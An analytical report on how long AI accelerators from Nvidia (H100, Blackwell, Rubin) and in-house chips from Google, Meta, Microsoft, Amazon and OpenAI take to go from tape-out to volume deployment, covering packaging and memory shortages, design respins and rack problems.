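Omdia's estimate of 300,000 H100s for spring 2023 looks high. At Epoch AI's central price of $30,700, they would have cost $9.2 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from all its computing products was only about $8.5 billion in the nearest fiscal quarter, judging from the growth rate in *NVDA Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2024). The estimate fits if buyers paid closer to $24,000, SemiAnalysis's price for each H100 on an eight-GPU board. Omdia also publicized the figure as 900 tons of H100s, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* explains that Omdia calculated the weight from the number of units, so the weight doesn't independently support the estimate.

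The two methods agree better for late 2023, because Omdia's total, reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, includes the cheaper A100s as well as H100s.

Later figures are harder to assign to the H100 alone. Nvidia expected systems with the H200, which has more memory, to ship from the second quarter of 2024, and it never reported the two chips' sales separately. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* cites 1.5 million Hopper accelerators for the last quarter of 2024, but calls that an upper bound because it includes the H20, a weaker version for China. Epoch AI's estimates for the same quarter, 680,000 H200s and about 350,000 H20s, add up to roughly a million. Huang said Nvidia had sold a total of 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million.

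On these numbers, Nvidia probably shipped its 100,000th H100 between February and June 2023, four to eight months after the first. Quarterly output then tripled between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

### What held back the first shipments

In autumn 2022 the H100 was unfinished, and its memory was new. Most H100s use HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, which had over 95% of the HBM3 market, began production only in June 2022, according to *AI Capacity Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). Since packaging and testing take about two months, Nvidia could hardly have shipped many H100s before August, even if it had plenty of dies.

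Weak demand partly limited volume over the following winter. Nvidia's data centre revenue fell by 6% in the quarter to January 2023, largely because of lower sales in China and because cloud companies paused their building plans, according to a summary of Nvidia's investor call. Demand for AI services then rose sharply, and within months Nvidia couldn't make enough to meet it.

### The packaging shortage of 2023

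The evidence that the supply of dies did not limit H100 output in 2023 is very strong. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5-nanometre capacity, because sales of PCs and phones were weak. Nvidia had ordered far more H100 wafers than it could package, and TSMC was storing them almost finished.

A rough calculation supports this. In July 2023, Nvidia planned to ship more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. About 60 H100 dies fit on a wafer, so at an assumed yield of 60%, Nvidia would have needed about 11,000 wafers a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped about 347,000 5-nanometre wafers in the first quarter of 2024, so the H100 would have used around 3% of them.

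Packaging and memory had no such slack, because AI accelerators already used most of the supply. Patel and colleagues called CoWoS "the real bottleneck". TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the same in September 2023. According to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023), he blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS. His statement is more credible because he was admitting to a shortage in his own company's service. TechPowerUp also quoted him as saying that TSMC was meeting about 80% of customers' needs. If that held for Nvidia, enough packaging would have raised its output by about a quarter, though customers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need.

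Nvidia's behaviour fits this account. It qualified extra suppliers for CoWoS packaging, and TechPowerUp, citing DigiTimes, reported that TSMC had decided to give it 10,000 more CoWoS wafers. In August 2023 Nvidia also told investors that supply of another data centre GPU, the L40S, was not limited by a part or process whose name is inaudible in CapEdge's transcript. The missing word is almost certainly "CoWoS", because the transcript has the same gap where other versions have that word. The L40S uses neither CoWoS nor HBM, so its easy supply confirms only that wafers were plentiful, not whether CoWoS or HBM was scarcer.

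Memory could have been almost as tight a constraint as packaging. Nearly all HBM3 came from one company, and Patel and colleagues described its supply as limited but growing. Epoch AI's figures, which start in 2024, suggest that packaging was the tighter constraint. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024, but only 64 to 68% of that year's HBM supply. Not all of the remaining HBM was available to Nvidia, because some went to Chinese firms that were stockpiling before export controls.

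Yole Group, a market research firm, disagreed in 2023. It concluded from Nvidia's results and sales forecast that the company's supply chain was "not significantly constrained". But output can grow quickly and still fall short of demand. Yole's main supporting figure was that GPUs took less than 11% of processor wafers in 2022, but that figure is about dies, which nobody thought were scarce.

Liu expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half, around March 2025, and he was about right. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of it in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second. These percentages depend on capacity figures interpolated between year-ends, so the shortage may have eased a quarter earlier or later. By late 2025 memory had become a tighter limit than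 CoWoS capacity, but Nvidia was by then mostly making Blackwell accelerators.

The stored wafers also matter for an agreement on AI chips, because an inspector who counted only new wafer starts would miss the accelerators made from them. In the worked example, a maker with 100,000 good dies in storage and enough memory could start packaging in month 1 and finish its 100,000th accelerator in month 6, a month before the starting case produces its first.

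### Chips or places to put them

A maker's sales can also stall because customers have nowhere to install the chips, and customers' building plans did slow H100 sales in the winter of 2022–23. Later evidence points to a shortage of chips instead. Omdia put the wait for H100 servers at 36 to 52 weeks in late 2023, when Meta and Microsoft were each buying as many as 150,000 H100s. Very large orders continued into 2024, including xAI's for its Colossus cluster.

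Nvidia's inventory was down to 3.2 months of sales in August 2023, lower than expected, and an analyst quoted by DIGITIMES thought it would keep falling unless TSMC added CoWoS capacity quickly. If sites had been the main limit, unsold accelerators would probably have piled up at Nvidia. The low inventory doesn't rule out a backlog at server makers or in customers' warehouses.

Because of this possible backlog, outsiders can't say exactly when 100,000 H100s were running. Nvidia had probably shipped more than 250,000 by the end of July 2023, and the big cloud companies were installing them in volume by August. Even if more than half were not yet installed, the H100 would have reached volume deployment by about October 2023, a year after its first shipments.

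## Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin: a late redesign and a faster successor

After the H100, Nvidia released two more accelerator generations: Blackwell in the winter of 2024–25 and Rubin in the summer of 2026. Nvidia had to fix Blackwell's design after customers already had samples, and the first large Blackwell racks overheated and leaked. Rubin reached customers without any publicly known respin. TSMC made the dies for both, so comparing them gives some idea of how much delay such problems cause. Blackwell's fix delayed it by about one quarter. Rubin's first sales were larger in dollars, but its lag from tape-out to first shipment was no shorter than the H100's.

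### How far Blackwell slipped

Huang announced Blackwell on March 18, 2024, and held up one of its accelerators on stage. The accelerator probably contained real silicon, because Nvidia sent samples to customers in its second fiscal quarter (late April to late July 2024). Nvidia hasn't published a tape-out date. If the silicon was real, Blackwell taped out in about September 2023 or earlier, assuming the usual six months from tape-out to finished chip. With priority lots, the tape-out could have been as late as the end of 2023.

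In May 2024 Huang told investors that production shipments would start that quarter and ramp up the next, and that customers should have data centres running the quarter after that. On this original schedule, Nvidia would have begun production within weeks of sampling, with hardly any time to act on what customers found.

On August 2, The Information, a technology news site, reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by three months or more. Nvidia confirmed part of the story when it reported its results on August 28. It said it had changed the Blackwell GPU's mask to improve yield and now expected to start ramping up production in the quarter from November to January. Huang said the change was complete and the chip had needed no functional changes. Nvidia shipped 13,000 sample GPUs in the quarter that ended in October, which is a lot for testing but very few for a product meant to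 sell in the hundreds of thousands.

Blackwell then brought in $11 billion, or 31% of data centre revenue, in the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025. At Epoch AI's price of $33,000 to $42,000 per accelerator, that is 260,000 to 330,000 accelerators. The true number is lower if the $11 billion includes other parts of the racks, but even at $100,000 for each accelerator and its share of the rack, Nvidia shipped more than 100,000. Blackwell's first substantial revenue and its volume shipment therefore fall in the same quarter.

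The ramp came one fiscal quarter later than Huang had scheduled in May, which matches the low end of The Information's estimate. Blackwell took at least 10 months, and probably more than a year, to get from tape-out to the start of its first volume quarter.

### A package that can bend

Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, a new type of TSMC packaging. The H100 uses an older type, CoWoS-S, in which the die and memory sit on a slab of silicon (an interposer) that carries the wiring between them. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) puts the practical limit for this kind of interposer at about 3.5 times the reticle limit, a size AMD's MI300 had already reached. Larger interposers cost more, and they are harder to handle because thin silicon is brittle.

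An organic base, made of plastic-like material with metal wiring inside, is less brittle than a silicon one but can't carry enough fast connections for a large accelerator. CoWoS-L therefore embeds small pieces of silicon, called bridges, in an organic base wherever the wiring has to be dense. The most important bridges join Blackwell's two dies, which exchange up to 10 terabytes of data per second. The packaging plant has to place these bridges very accurately.

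The difficulty is that silicon and organic materials expand by different amounts when they get hot. Silicon lengthens by roughly 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius. A typical figure for organic packaging material is 15. For a piece 50 millimetres wide that warms by 100 degrees:

silicon: 50 mm × 0.000003 × 100 = 0.015 mm

organic material: 50 mm × 0.000015 × 100 = 0.075 mm

The difference is 0.06 millimetres, and the finest solder joints in such a package are only a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. Because solder fixes the layers together, they move less than this in practice, but the package bends like the two-metal strip in an old thermostat. Bending can crack some joints and leave others open. The package goes through large temperature changes when the plant melts the solder, and smaller ones whenever the accelerator starts or stops work.

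### Nvidia's account and SemiAnalysis's

In Copenhagen in October 2024, Huang said that Blackwell worked but that a design flaw had caused low yields, which he called "100% Nvidia's fault". He credited TSMC with helping Nvidia recover and dismissed reports of tension between the two companies.

SemiAnalysis had blamed the package two days after the first report of a delay. Patel and colleagues wrote that the mix of silicon dies, silicon bridges and organic material had caused warping. They reported rumours that Nvidia needed to redesign the bridges, as well as the top few metal layers and the solder bumps of the Blackwell die. They also blamed a shortage of CoWoS-L capacity at TSMC, which was building a new CoWoS-L plant and converting lines that had made CoWoS-S. A line produces nothing for part of its conversion.

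The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The top metal layers of a die connect it to the package, so a designer might well change them to fix a packaging problem. The factory prints those layers through masks, so Nvidia could truthfully call the fix a mask change. It would also change only the wiring, which is the quicker kind of respin.

The dates fit a wiring change better than a transistor change. By the earlier estimates for an 80-layer chip, corrected and packaged parts arrive at most about 14 weeks after a wiring change and 25 weeks after a transistor change. Huang called the change complete on August 28. Fourteen weeks from then is early December, and 25 weeks is mid-February 2025, after Nvidia's $11 billion quarter had closed. A transistor change is still possible, because the corrected masks may have reached the factory some weeks before Huang spoke, and 25 weeks is the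 slow end of the range.

Nvidia's account explains why the samples worked even though Nvidia couldn't yet make the chip in quantity. It also fits the company's financial results for the quarter to July 2024, which included a charge for low-yielding Blackwell material. Huang's statement is credible where it admits a fault, but it is weaker evidence that TSMC had no share in the problem, because Nvidia depends on TSMC and had good reason to protect it.

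The packaging account explains more of the shortfall in output. Patel and colleagues expected the problems to reduce Blackwell's volumes more than they delayed its first shipments, and said Nvidia and TSMC had been aiming for over a million chips a quarter. Nvidia shipped no more than about a third of that in its first volume quarter, based on the revenue estimate above. Low yield alone could have caused the shortfall, but a shortage of packaging lines would have kept output down even after the new masks had fixed the yield.

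SemiAnalysis was partly wrong about the consequences. It reported that Nvidia was effectively cancelling the eight-GPU B200 server boards, apart from small early volumes, and preparing a simpler single-die accelerator, the B200A, that older packaging lines could handle. But cloud companies were renting out eight-GPU B200 servers in 2025. This doesn't count against the physical explanation, though the bridge redesign is still only a rumour. Most likely, the die and the package didn't fit together well enough, and Nvidia corrected at least the die.

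### Heat, leaks and cables in the GB200 racks

Nvidia's main Blackwell product was a rack, the GB200 NVL72. Each of its 18 computing trays holds four Blackwell accelerators and two of Nvidia's Grace processors. More than 5,000 copper cables join the accelerators to switches in the same rack. At 1,200 watts each, the 72 accelerators draw about 86 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues put the whole rack's power draw at about 125 kilowatts, when most data centres allowed for 12 to 20 per rack.

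Fans can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so the rack needs liquid cooling. In August 2024 suppliers were already struggling with overheating, unreliable power delivery, complicated circuit boards and water leaking from the quick-release connectors. SemiAnalysis judged that most of these problems were minor and had not caused the reduced volumes. That was reasonable while Nvidia had few good accelerators to put in the racks, but the problems with the racks mattered more once the supply of accelerators improved.

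Dell delivered the first GB200 NVL72 racks to CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, in November 2024. The same month, The Information reported that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack design several times because of overheating. Nvidia replied that such changes were normal. In January 2025, The Information reported that the first racks were still overheating and had faulty connections between chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. By then, TrendForce had moved its forecast for peak shipments to the second or third quarter of 2025. In late May, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's suppliers had solved the main problems, including leaks, software faults and bad connections, and were increasing shipments.

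The racks therefore took about two quarters to get from first delivery to steady output. Some of that time was normal, since production of any new rack takes time to ramp up. The problems are barely visible in Nvidia's revenue, because customers could buy the same generation of accelerator in eight-GPU servers and because Nvidia often books a sale before a server maker has finished the rack.

Even a working rack didn't have all its accelerators in use. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia advised customers to keep at least one computing tray, which holds four of the rack's 72 accelerators (almost 6%), in reserve so that they could take faulty accelerators offline. Customers also needed months more to train their first models on the new racks.

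### Counting Blackwells

Huang's figure of six million Blackwell GPUs covered the first four quarters of production. Nvidia's revenue confirms that he was counting dies, of which each accelerator has two. Six million accelerators would have cost $198 billion at $33,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range, but Nvidia's revenue from all its products in those quarters was about $187 billion. Three million accelerators would have cost $99 billion to $126 billion, which leaves room for Nvidia's other sales.

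Kress's statement in May 2025 that major cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week also needs correcting. The figure makes sense only as a total for all of them. A thousand racks hold 72,000 accelerators, so four companies at that rate would have installed 3.7 million in a quarter, more than Nvidia shipped in the whole first year. Three months later, Nvidia said its entire production rate was about 1,000 racks a week.

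At 1,000 racks a week, customers install 100,000 accelerators in ten days. Blackwell had therefore almost certainly reached volume deployment by the end of May 2025. It may have done so as early as February, if customers needed about two months to install the accelerators Nvidia shipped in December. Blackwell took at least 14 months to reach volume deployment if it taped out at the end of 2023, and longer if it taped out earlier.

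### When Rubin taped out

During a visit to Taiwan on August 22, 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had taped out six new chips at TSMC for the Rubin generation, including the Rubin GPU and Vera, the processor that replaces Grace. On October 28 he said that the first Rubin GPUs were back in Nvidia's lab. Sixty-seven days is very little time to make masks, process wafers and package a large accelerator, so working backwards from October 28 gives a better estimate of the tape-out date than using August 22.

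| Assumed pace | First masks | Fabrication | Packaging and test | Implied tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's best published pace | 10 days | 48 days | 2 weeks | August 17, 2025 |
| Three months in the factory | 10 days | 91 days | 4 weeks | June 21, 2025 |
| Four months in the factory | 10 days | 122 days | 6 weeks | May 7, 2025 |

The first row assumes 80 layers at 0.6 days each, a pace TSMC reached on much older processes. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, for which SemiAnalysis's general figure of three to four months is a better guide. An August tape-out is just possible if TSMC gave Nvidia's wafers priority at every machine. June is more likely, and it is consistent with Huang's statement that the chips had taped out, since he did not say when.

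Analysts at Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group, also put the GPU's first tape-out in late June. They said Nvidia was redesigning the chip and would tape it out again in September or October, which Nvidia denied. A tape-out that late couldn't have produced the GPUs Huang described in October. Huang also didn't say how long those GPUs had been in the lab, so the actual tape-out date could be earlier than the table suggests.

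The work after first silicon took most of another year. Nvidia sent the first Rubin samples to customers in late February 2026, roughly four months after Huang's remark about the lab. Its first announcement of "full production", in January, therefore came before any customer had tested the product. Nvidia (2026) made a similar announcement on May 31, with production shipments still due in the fall.

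### The doubts of summer 2026

By June 2026, suppliers were responding to talk of a Rubin delay. Lee (2026) reported in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* that server supply chain companies expected the product transition to finish in the second quarter and business to pick up from the third. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that on July 15 Huang said Nvidia was on track, and the company said its roadmap was intact.

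Nvidia and the suppliers had money at stake, so their denials were weak evidence. Machines running at customers' sites were stronger evidence. By July 22, Rubin racks were running at four cloud companies. Nvidia's August 26 results named five partners with running racks: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius (Nvidia, 2026). That statement would be true even if each company had only one rack running.

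Nvidia shipped the first Vera Rubin racks for revenue in August, slightly ahead of the fall date in the May release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. On the August investor call, Kress forecast that Rubin would make up about 20% of data centre revenue in the quarter to October, and the actual share was close to that. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the November call, reports that Kress described the quarter as Rubin's first of volume shipments.

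The rumours about a later product, a 144-accelerator rack called Kyber, may have been better founded. Nvidia planned to introduce it in 2027, but people in the industry were saying that it had been delayed to 2028. Shilov noted that Huang's assurances in July didn't address this.

### Rubin's lag, and whether it was really faster

Rubin took about 14 months (range 11 to 16) to go from tape-out in late June 2025 to first revenue shipments in mid-August 2026. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the tape-out date. The lag from tape-out to the end of the first volume quarter was about 16 months (range 14 to almost 18). The H100 took 10 to 15 months from tape-out to first shipment, so Nvidia's lag doesn't appear to have shortened between 2022 and 2026.

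| Milestone | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | end of 2023 at the latest | May to August 2025 |
| First silicon | by March 2024 | by October 2025 |
| Customer samples | April to July 2024 | February 2026 |
| Known respin | mask change, complete by August 2024 | none |
| First volume quarter | November 2024 to January 2025 | August to October 2026 |
| Revenue in that quarter | $11 billion | about $20 billion |
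| Share of data centre revenue | 31% | almost 19% |

Nvidia has called Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history, as it did Blackwell's in February 2025. This is true in dollars, but Blackwell's first quarter made up a larger share of the company's sales. Comparing the computing power delivered requires the number of accelerators, and Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price. If a Rubin accelerator with its share of the rack sold for twice Epoch AI's Blackwell price, $20 billion would cover 240,000 to 300,000 accelerators, about the same number as for Blackwell.

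Rubin's lead over Blackwell was clearer after delivery. According to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), the largest cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the Grace Blackwell racks took. The article doesn't specify which event marks the start of that month or how many racks it covers, and Nvidia's customers presumably assigned their most experienced teams to the first racks.

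Rubin had probably reached volume deployment by about November 2026. Even at $100,000 each, Nvidia would have shipped 200,000 Rubin accelerators in the quarter. If shipments rose steadily, it would have shipped the first 100,000 by early October. Allowing a month for installation puts volume deployment in early November, 15 to 18 months after tape-out. The date would be closer to the end of the year if some customers took longer than the cloud companies to install their racks.

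### Why Rubin had less trouble

The best-supported reason for Rubin's faster deployment is that its rack design was already familiar. Nvidia describes Rubin as the third generation to use the design, after GB200 and GB300 (the version with the improved Blackwell Ultra accelerator). By the time Rubin arrived, server makers had spent more than a year building liquid-cooled racks of 72 accelerators, and data centres had learned to supply them with power and water. Nvidia had also removed the cables inside the computing trays, and said in January 2026 that this made assembly and repair up to 18 times faster. Experience with earlier racks would directly shorten installation, the stage where Rubin's gain is easiest to see.

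Rubin also uses the same type of packaging as Blackwell, CoWoS-L. By October 2025, TSMC had packaged about three million Blackwell accelerators this way, encountered the warping problem at scale, and finished much of the conversion of its lines. This experience probably helped Nvidia avoid another late mask change, though nobody outside the companies knows Rubin's yield. But Rubin moved to a newer chip process and a new type of memory, HBM4, and its rack could not work until several other new chips were all ready.

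Nvidia also ordered parts in quantity before customers had finished testing. Based on the delays given earlier, a wafer takes five to six months to become a sold accelerator. The accelerators Nvidia sold in mid-August 2026 therefore began as wafers in February or early March, around the time customers received their first samples. Those it sold at the end of October began by mid-May. Nvidia must have committed to most of the quarter's output while customers were still testing.

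Nvidia's accounts are consistent with early production of Rubin. The company reported inventories of $31.6 billion in late July 2026, up from $21.4 billion six months earlier. Total sales were also growing quickly, and Nvidia doesn't say how much of the stock was for Rubin, so only part of the increase is evidence of early production. Tom's Hardware quotes Kress as saying in August that every major cloud company had already placed orders.

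Early orders explain why Rubin's first quarter was so large, but not why it went smoothly. Nvidia also started Blackwell production early, and had to write down the low-yielding material that resulted.

Nvidia also left more time in Rubin's schedule, which may matter as much as any of these reasons. It planned for more than five months between the first samples and the first production shipments. Its May 2024 plan for Blackwell had put both in the same quarter, but after the mask change the actual gap was also about half a year. Part of Rubin's reputation for speed comes from a schedule that already allowed for the time Blackwell had lost.

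How Nvidia allocated its supply may also have shortened the last step. According to the account of the November call on 东方财富网, Nvidia first considers whether a customer's site and financing are ready. Racks sent to finished buildings start running sooner than racks allocated by order date.

### A new generation every year

Nvidia now plans a new data centre product each year. Its roadmap lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a generation called Feynman for 2028, and Kerravala reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. The yearly interval between products is separate from the time each chip takes to get from design to volume.

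Little's law, used earlier for wafers in a factory, connects them. If Nvidia tapes out one new generation a year and each takes 14 to 18 months to complete its first volume quarter, the average number of generations between those two milestones is:

1 per year × 1.2 to 1.5 years = 1.2 to 1.5 generations

So Nvidia always has at least one generation in that stage, and for part of the year it has two. If Rubin Ultra ships in August 2027 with the same lag as Rubin, Nvidia taped it out between about April and September 2026, when it was still preparing the first Rubin racks or had only just started shipping them. The engineers who finish one design have to settle much of the next before they know how the first performs in customers' data centres.

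The yearly schedule works best when most of the system stays the same. GB300 kept the GB200 rack, and in August 2025 Nvidia said that factories had switched to GB300 within weeks and were again making about 1,000 racks a week. Kyber, the new rack for Rubin Ultra, would be a larger change. If it is delayed to 2028, as rumoured, the Rubin Ultra accelerators may be ready before the rack, and Nvidia would need to sell them in an existing design or wait.

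## Accelerators from AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Nvidia's H100 and Rubin each took somewhere between 10 and 16 months from tape-out to first shipment. Other companies have published much shorter times, including 22 days for Google's first accelerator. Most of these companies design chips for their own data centres, which saves time, but most of the published times also cover only a small part of the process.

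### What a company saves by designing for itself

Nvidia's accelerators have to run almost any customer's software in data centers that Nvidia doesn't control, so customers need samples and time to test them. With Rubin, more than five months passed between the first samples and the first production shipments. A company that makes accelerators for its own use can put the first good chips into its servers and run real work on them while testing continues. If a chip fails, the company moves the work to another machine.

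It also needs less software. Nvidia has to support thousands of programs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) reports that six programs made up 95% of the work on Google's first TPU.

These savings all come after first silicon. TSMC takes as long to make an in-house chip as one of Nvidia's, and a smaller buyer may wait longer for a place on the packaging lines. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that OpenAI's chip competes with Google's and Meta's for the same lines, which could slow its deployment more than any design work. OpenAI's partner Broadcom also supplies Google's TPUs, so OpenAI probably gets better access through Broadcom than it would alone. A company's first accelerator is also at a disadvantage because its engineers have no existing software or rack design to build on.

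The best-known published figures start and end at different points:

| Chip | Published figure | Starts at | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | 22 days | first tested silicon | applications running in data centres |
| Google's first TPU | 15 months | start of the project | deployment in data centres |
| Meta's second MTIA | under 9 months | first silicon | production models running in 16 regions |
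| Microsoft's Maia 200 | less than half the time of comparable programmes | first silicon | first rack in a data centre |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | under a year | announcement of the Project Rainier cluster | nearly 500,000 chips in use |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | 9 months | initial design | tape-out |

Only the Amazon figure ends with a known number of chips.

### Google's 22 days

Norm Jouppi, who led the design of Google's first TPU, wrote in a May 2016 company blog post that the chips were running applications at full speed in Google's data centres within 22 days of "first tested silicon". The 22 days exclude the design work, the months in the factory and at least some of the first tests. Jouppi did not specify how many chips were running applications by then.

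Jouppi and colleagues report that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, so the 22 days from first silicon to deployment were about a twentieth of the project.

To avoid delaying deployment, the team also put the chip on a card that plugged into a disk-drive slot in Google's existing servers. The server's main processor sent the TPU its instructions, which made the chip simpler to design and debug. TSMC's 28-nanometre process was mature by then, and the card used ordinary memory chips, so Google didn't have to wait for HBM or advanced packaging. It also didn't need new racks or liquid cooling. The 22 days therefore show how quickly a company can start using a simple chip in servers it already owns, but they are a poor guide to how long it takes to deploy a modern accelerator that arrives as part of a new liquid-cooled rack.

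Jouppi also wrote that Google had been running TPUs for more than a year before it told the public about them. This matters more for an AI agreement, because anyone relying on announcements to detect the new accelerator would have had no warning before it was in use.

Google now rents its TPUs to other companies, so it has reason to announce them earlier. It presented Ironwood, its seventh generation, in April 2025 and made it generally available that November. Google didn't say when it had first silicon, so those dates don't show how long the chip took to get from first silicon to general availability. Millward (2026) reports in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom, a Google supplier, began production shipments of the next-generation TPU 8i in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026.

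### Meta's nine months

Meta's second MTIA chip mainly runs the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. In April 2024 Meta wrote that the chip had gone from first silicon to running production models in 16 regions in less than nine months. A region is a data centre location, so the chip was widely distributed, but the number of regions doesn't show how many chips Meta had installed. One 72-chip rack in each region would total only 1,152 chips.

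Rubin also took about nine months to get from first silicon, in October 2025 at the latest, to racks running at four cloud companies in July 2026. Meta got further in that time. Its chips were doing everyday work at many sites, while some of the Rubin racks may have been only for testing.

Meta credited its speed partly to software. Code for the first MTIA chip worked on the second, which was running real traffic within days. The hardware was also fairly undemanding. Each chip draws about 90 watts, compared with 1,200 for a Blackwell accelerator. It uses the kind of memory found in phones and laptops, so Meta avoided the shortages of HBM and CoWoS packaging that held back the H100 in 2023.

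Engineers at Meta later reported that, late in the process, they raised the chip's clock speed from the planned 1.1 gigahertz to 1.35. They also turned on error correction for the memory after finding more errors than they had expected, although this reduced speed somewhat. Meta could make both changes as it learned how the chips behaved, whereas an outside customer would have wanted these settings decided before buying.

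In March 2026 Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. That is above this report's volume deployment threshold of 100,000, but the total covers more than one type of chip, and each chip is far less powerful than an Nvidia accelerator.

### Microsoft's delay and its record

In June 2025, The Information reported that Microsoft's next AI chip, code-named Braga, was at least six months late, with mass production moved from 2025 to 2026. The report attributed the delay to unexpected design changes, staff shortages and high turnover. Microsoft launched the chip as Maia 200 in January 2026 and had already installed it in a data centre in Iowa, where it was running. Microsoft said that AI models ran on the chip within days of the first packaged part arriving, and that the time from first silicon to the first data centre rack was less than half that of comparable programmes.

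Both accounts can be true, because design changes and staff shortages mostly cause delays before tape-out, and Microsoft starts counting only when the chips come back from the factory. A chip can therefore be half a year late and still go quickly from first silicon to deployment. Some of the extra time before tape-out may have helped, because Microsoft could use it to test its software and racks in simulation.

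Microsoft's figure is hard to use because the company did not name the comparable programmes or give the number of months. If those programmes took nine months, like Rubin, Maia 200 took less than four and a half. If Microsoft was comparing the chip with its own Maia 100, the time could be quite different. The interval also ends with a single rack, which a company with its own data centre can fill with early parts long before the factory reaches full output.

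### Amazon's Trainium and Project Rainier

Amazon announced Trainium2 in November 2023 and began renting it to customers in December 2024, when it also previewed Trainium3. It made Trainium3 available in December 2025. Each chip took about 12 months to go from announcement to general availability, but that interval mainly reflects the schedule of Amazon's annual cloud conference, where it made all these announcements. Amazon hasn't published a tape-out or first-silicon date for either chip.

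The period after launch is better documented. Amazon announced Project Rainier, a very large cluster of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, in December 2024. On October 29, 2025, it said the cluster was in use with nearly 500,000 chips. If Amazon had switched on the same number each month, the cluster would have passed 100,000 in early February 2025. Installation normally starts slowly, so spring is more likely, though Amazon's Trainium2 chips at other sites could have brought the total to 100,000 sooner. Trainium2 therefore probably reached volume deployment in the first half of 2025, about three to six months after customers could first rent it. The H100 took about a year from first shipment to reach that point.

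That comparison favours Amazon, because a company can install chips in its own data centres for months before it opens a service to the public. Amazon also had one customer, Anthropic, that could use almost all the chips it made. Anthropic's engineers write low-level code for Trainium and have contributed to Amazon's software for the chip, so Amazon did not have to make half a million chips easy for thousands of customers to use.

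Smaller customers had a harder time, and Trainium2 was still of little use to them more than half a year after it went on sale. In an internal Amazon document from July 2025, which Business Insider reported on late that year, the AI company Cohere complained that the chip performed worse than the H100 and that access to it was very limited.

### Jalapeño: nine months to tape-out, and at least 13 since

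OpenAI's Jalapeño is an accelerator for inference, which means running finished models rather than training them. OpenAI has described the chip's nine-month development cycle as probably the fastest ever for an advanced chip of this kind. But in its announcement, OpenAI defined the nine months as "from design to production" in the summary and as initial design to tape-out in the main text. Only the second can be right, because in late August 2026 OpenAI was still testing whether the chip was ready for production.

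Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, so the nine months would have begun in about February 2025. OpenAI had begun hiring the team in mid-2024, so its nine-month figure leaves out about seven months of preparation.

Outside comparisons have the same problem. Schwiger's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* compares the nine months with the 18 to 24 months that an advanced chip usually takes to develop. Futurum Group uses the same range for the time from concept to tape-out, and calls it fast. But *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* gives that range for the time from the start of design to installation in a data centre. Measured that way, Jalapeño had already taken 22 months by early December 2026.

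Shan and colleagues wrote on August 25, 2026 that OpenAI had spent about three months on bring-up with real silicon. First silicon therefore arrived around late May, six months after tape-out, which is the usual interval.

OpenAI's software also progressed quickly. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that engineers using the company's coding AI got three open-weight models (models anyone can download) running well within two months, although none had been in the original production plan. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. They watched some of the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. If other companies can do the same, AI may considerably shorten the software part of bring-up.

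The schedule for deployment has moved in the other direction:

| Date of statement | Source | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | internal target, as reported | roll-out in April–June 2026 |
| September 2025 | press report | July–September 2026 at the earliest |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom | first racks in the second half of 2026 |
| June and August 2026 | OpenAI | first deployment by the end of 2026 |
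| August 2026 | Shan and colleagues | gradual ramp during 2027, with most output late in the year |
| December 2026 | unnamed person, as reported | large-scale shipments from the end of 2027 |

The first two rows come from Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, and the third comes from Converge Digest. The chip taped out too late to meet the original target, because a November tape-out doesn't produce finished chips until about May.

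No public report had shown Jalapeño working in a data centre by December 5, 2026. Millward reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had started shipping the chip in the quarter that ended on August 2. But on August 25 Shan and colleagues expected it to be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples. Both statements could be true if Broadcom was counting those samples as shipments. OpenAI could still meet its deadline by switching on a few racks in December, though that wouldn't add much computing power.

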